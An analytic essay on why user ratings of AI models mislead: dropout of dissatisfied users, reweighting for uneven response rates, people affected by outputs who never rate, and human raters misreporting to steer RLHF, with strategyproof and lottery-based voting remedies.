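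People who stop using a product also stop rating it. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Xiu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a study from Apple, gives an example in which 60% of an assistant's users are satisfied, and dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to return. Suppose that of 1,000 users, 80% of the satisfied and 50% of the dissatisfied return, and 200 new users join, 60% of them satisfied. A survey of active users would then include 600 satisfied and 280 dissatisfied people, a satisfaction rate of 68%.

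The 30-point gap is an assumption. In a comparison of about 14,000 users of a real voice assistant, one unhelpful response reduced the probability of returning by at most 3.2 points. That effect peaked about a day later and was no longer significant after about a week. With a gap of 3.2 points, the survey would overstate satisfaction by less than one point. But repeated failures could have a larger effect. New users who gave up within a month had worded their requests less predictably than those who stayed, and the assistant was nearly three times as likely to fail on unusual requests as on ordinary ones. So over time, the remaining users are increasingly those whose requests the assistant already handles well.

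### Reweighting the ratings

Survey researchers often correct for uneven response by giving more weight to people from groups that respond less. If people in a group rate with probability e, each of their ratings gets a weight of 1/e, so that it also represents similar people who did not rate.

| | Casual users | Daily users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Share who rate | 0.2% | 2% |
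| Ratings | 160 | 400 |
| Approval among raters | 50% | 90% |
| Weight of each rating | 500 | 50 |

The unweighted approval rate is 79%, because daily users supply most of the ratings. The weighted rate is 58%.

This correction works only if, within each group, the decision to rate is unrelated to what the person would have said. If satisfied casual users are half as likely to rate as dissatisfied ones, 67% of casual users are satisfied, and the overall figure should be 71%. Xiu and colleagues make a similar assumption when they compare the effects of helpful and unhelpful responses. They weight users to adjust for device, type of request and past activity, and assume that no unmeasured factor matters. A developer has similar records, but they don't include the mood or opinion of users who don't rate.

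Reweighting can also remove useful information. Suppose the people harmed by A rate three times as often because they have three times as much at stake. The developer may be able to identify them, perhaps because they share a medical condition. If it then gives their ratings a third of the weight, A's approval rises from 33% to 60% and A beats B again. A developer needs to know why a group responds more before reweighting its ratings. To find out, it could ask a random sample of users both to rate a response and to describe what they gained or lost, and then check which of them would have rated without being asked.

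If only one person in 10,000 from some group rates, a single careless click counts as 10,000 opinions. Xiu and colleagues therefore prefer weights that put less emphasis on extreme cases, but these weights change which population the average describes.

People who never use the chatbot can't rate its outputs, so there are no ratings from them to weight. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that ChatGPT accepts feedback only from someone who has first sent it a message. If someone uses it to write a misleading sales letter, the ratings leave out the people who receive the letter, however the developer weights the writer's thumbs-up. Giving more weight to users who resemble the recipients would help only if writing such a letter felt much the same as receiving one.

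### Raters who try to steer the result

Some raters may also misreport their views to influence training. Low response rates make this easier, because if ordinary users rate 0.6% of responses, someone who rates every response has as much influence as about 170 of those users.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study misreporting by raters in pairwise comparisons. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. They prove that two existing methods, one of which is *MaxMin-RLHF*, are not strategyproof. Under the other method, one dishonest rater can, in the worst case, reduce average welfare almost to zero by exaggerating a preference about a feature that affects nobody's welfare.

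With k raters, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare, or 1% with 100 raters. The proof relies on a classic theorem in voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed outputs. Suppose the fixed rater gains 1 from output X and 0.99 from Y, while everyone else gains nothing from X and 1 from Y. The method picks X, which gives an average benefit of 1/k, although Y would have given nearly 1. If the method instead chooses between two fixed outputs, both may be worthless.

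The researchers accept a small incentive to misreport. They estimate each rater's preferences separately, take the median for each feature of the output, and allow cautiously for errors in the estimates. A rater on one side of the median can't move it by exaggerating further in that direction. The remaining incentive shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons, but the method needs a lot of data. One term in its error bound grows with k/√n, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons per rater. If the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep that term constant. The method also requires that a model can adjust each feature independently, and that the raters represent the population, which volunteers may not. Medians, like majority votes, ignore how strongly raters prefer one output to another.

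In *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations*, Núñez and Pivato are more optimistic because they don't require honesty to be best in every possible situation. They add a small lottery to an ordinary voting rule. With probability q, the organisers pick one voter and two options at random, and that voter's stated preference decides between them. Otherwise, the ordinary rule decides the outcome. Lying can only hurt a voter who is picked, and otherwise it helps only if the vote is nearly tied. If voters think a near-tie is unlikely enough, honesty is their best strategy, and q can shrink towards zero as the population grows.

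They prove a similar result for approval voting, in which an honest voter approves the options they value more than the average option. A lottery that encourages honest voting would pick one voter and one option at random, choose that option if the voter approved it, and otherwise choose at random from the full list.

A near-tie must seem unlikely even compared with a rater's chance of being picked, which is one in 100 million with a million raters and q at 1%. Someone who expects a clear 60–40 result will think a near-tie is far less likely than that. But someone who thinks each of the others is equally likely, independently, to favour either of the two leading outputs will put the chance of a near-tie at roughly one in a thousand, and might still gain by misreporting. The lottery also has to actually be run, so a developer would occasionally have to release a model that one random user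 preferred. That may be acceptable for a choice of writing style but not for medical advice.
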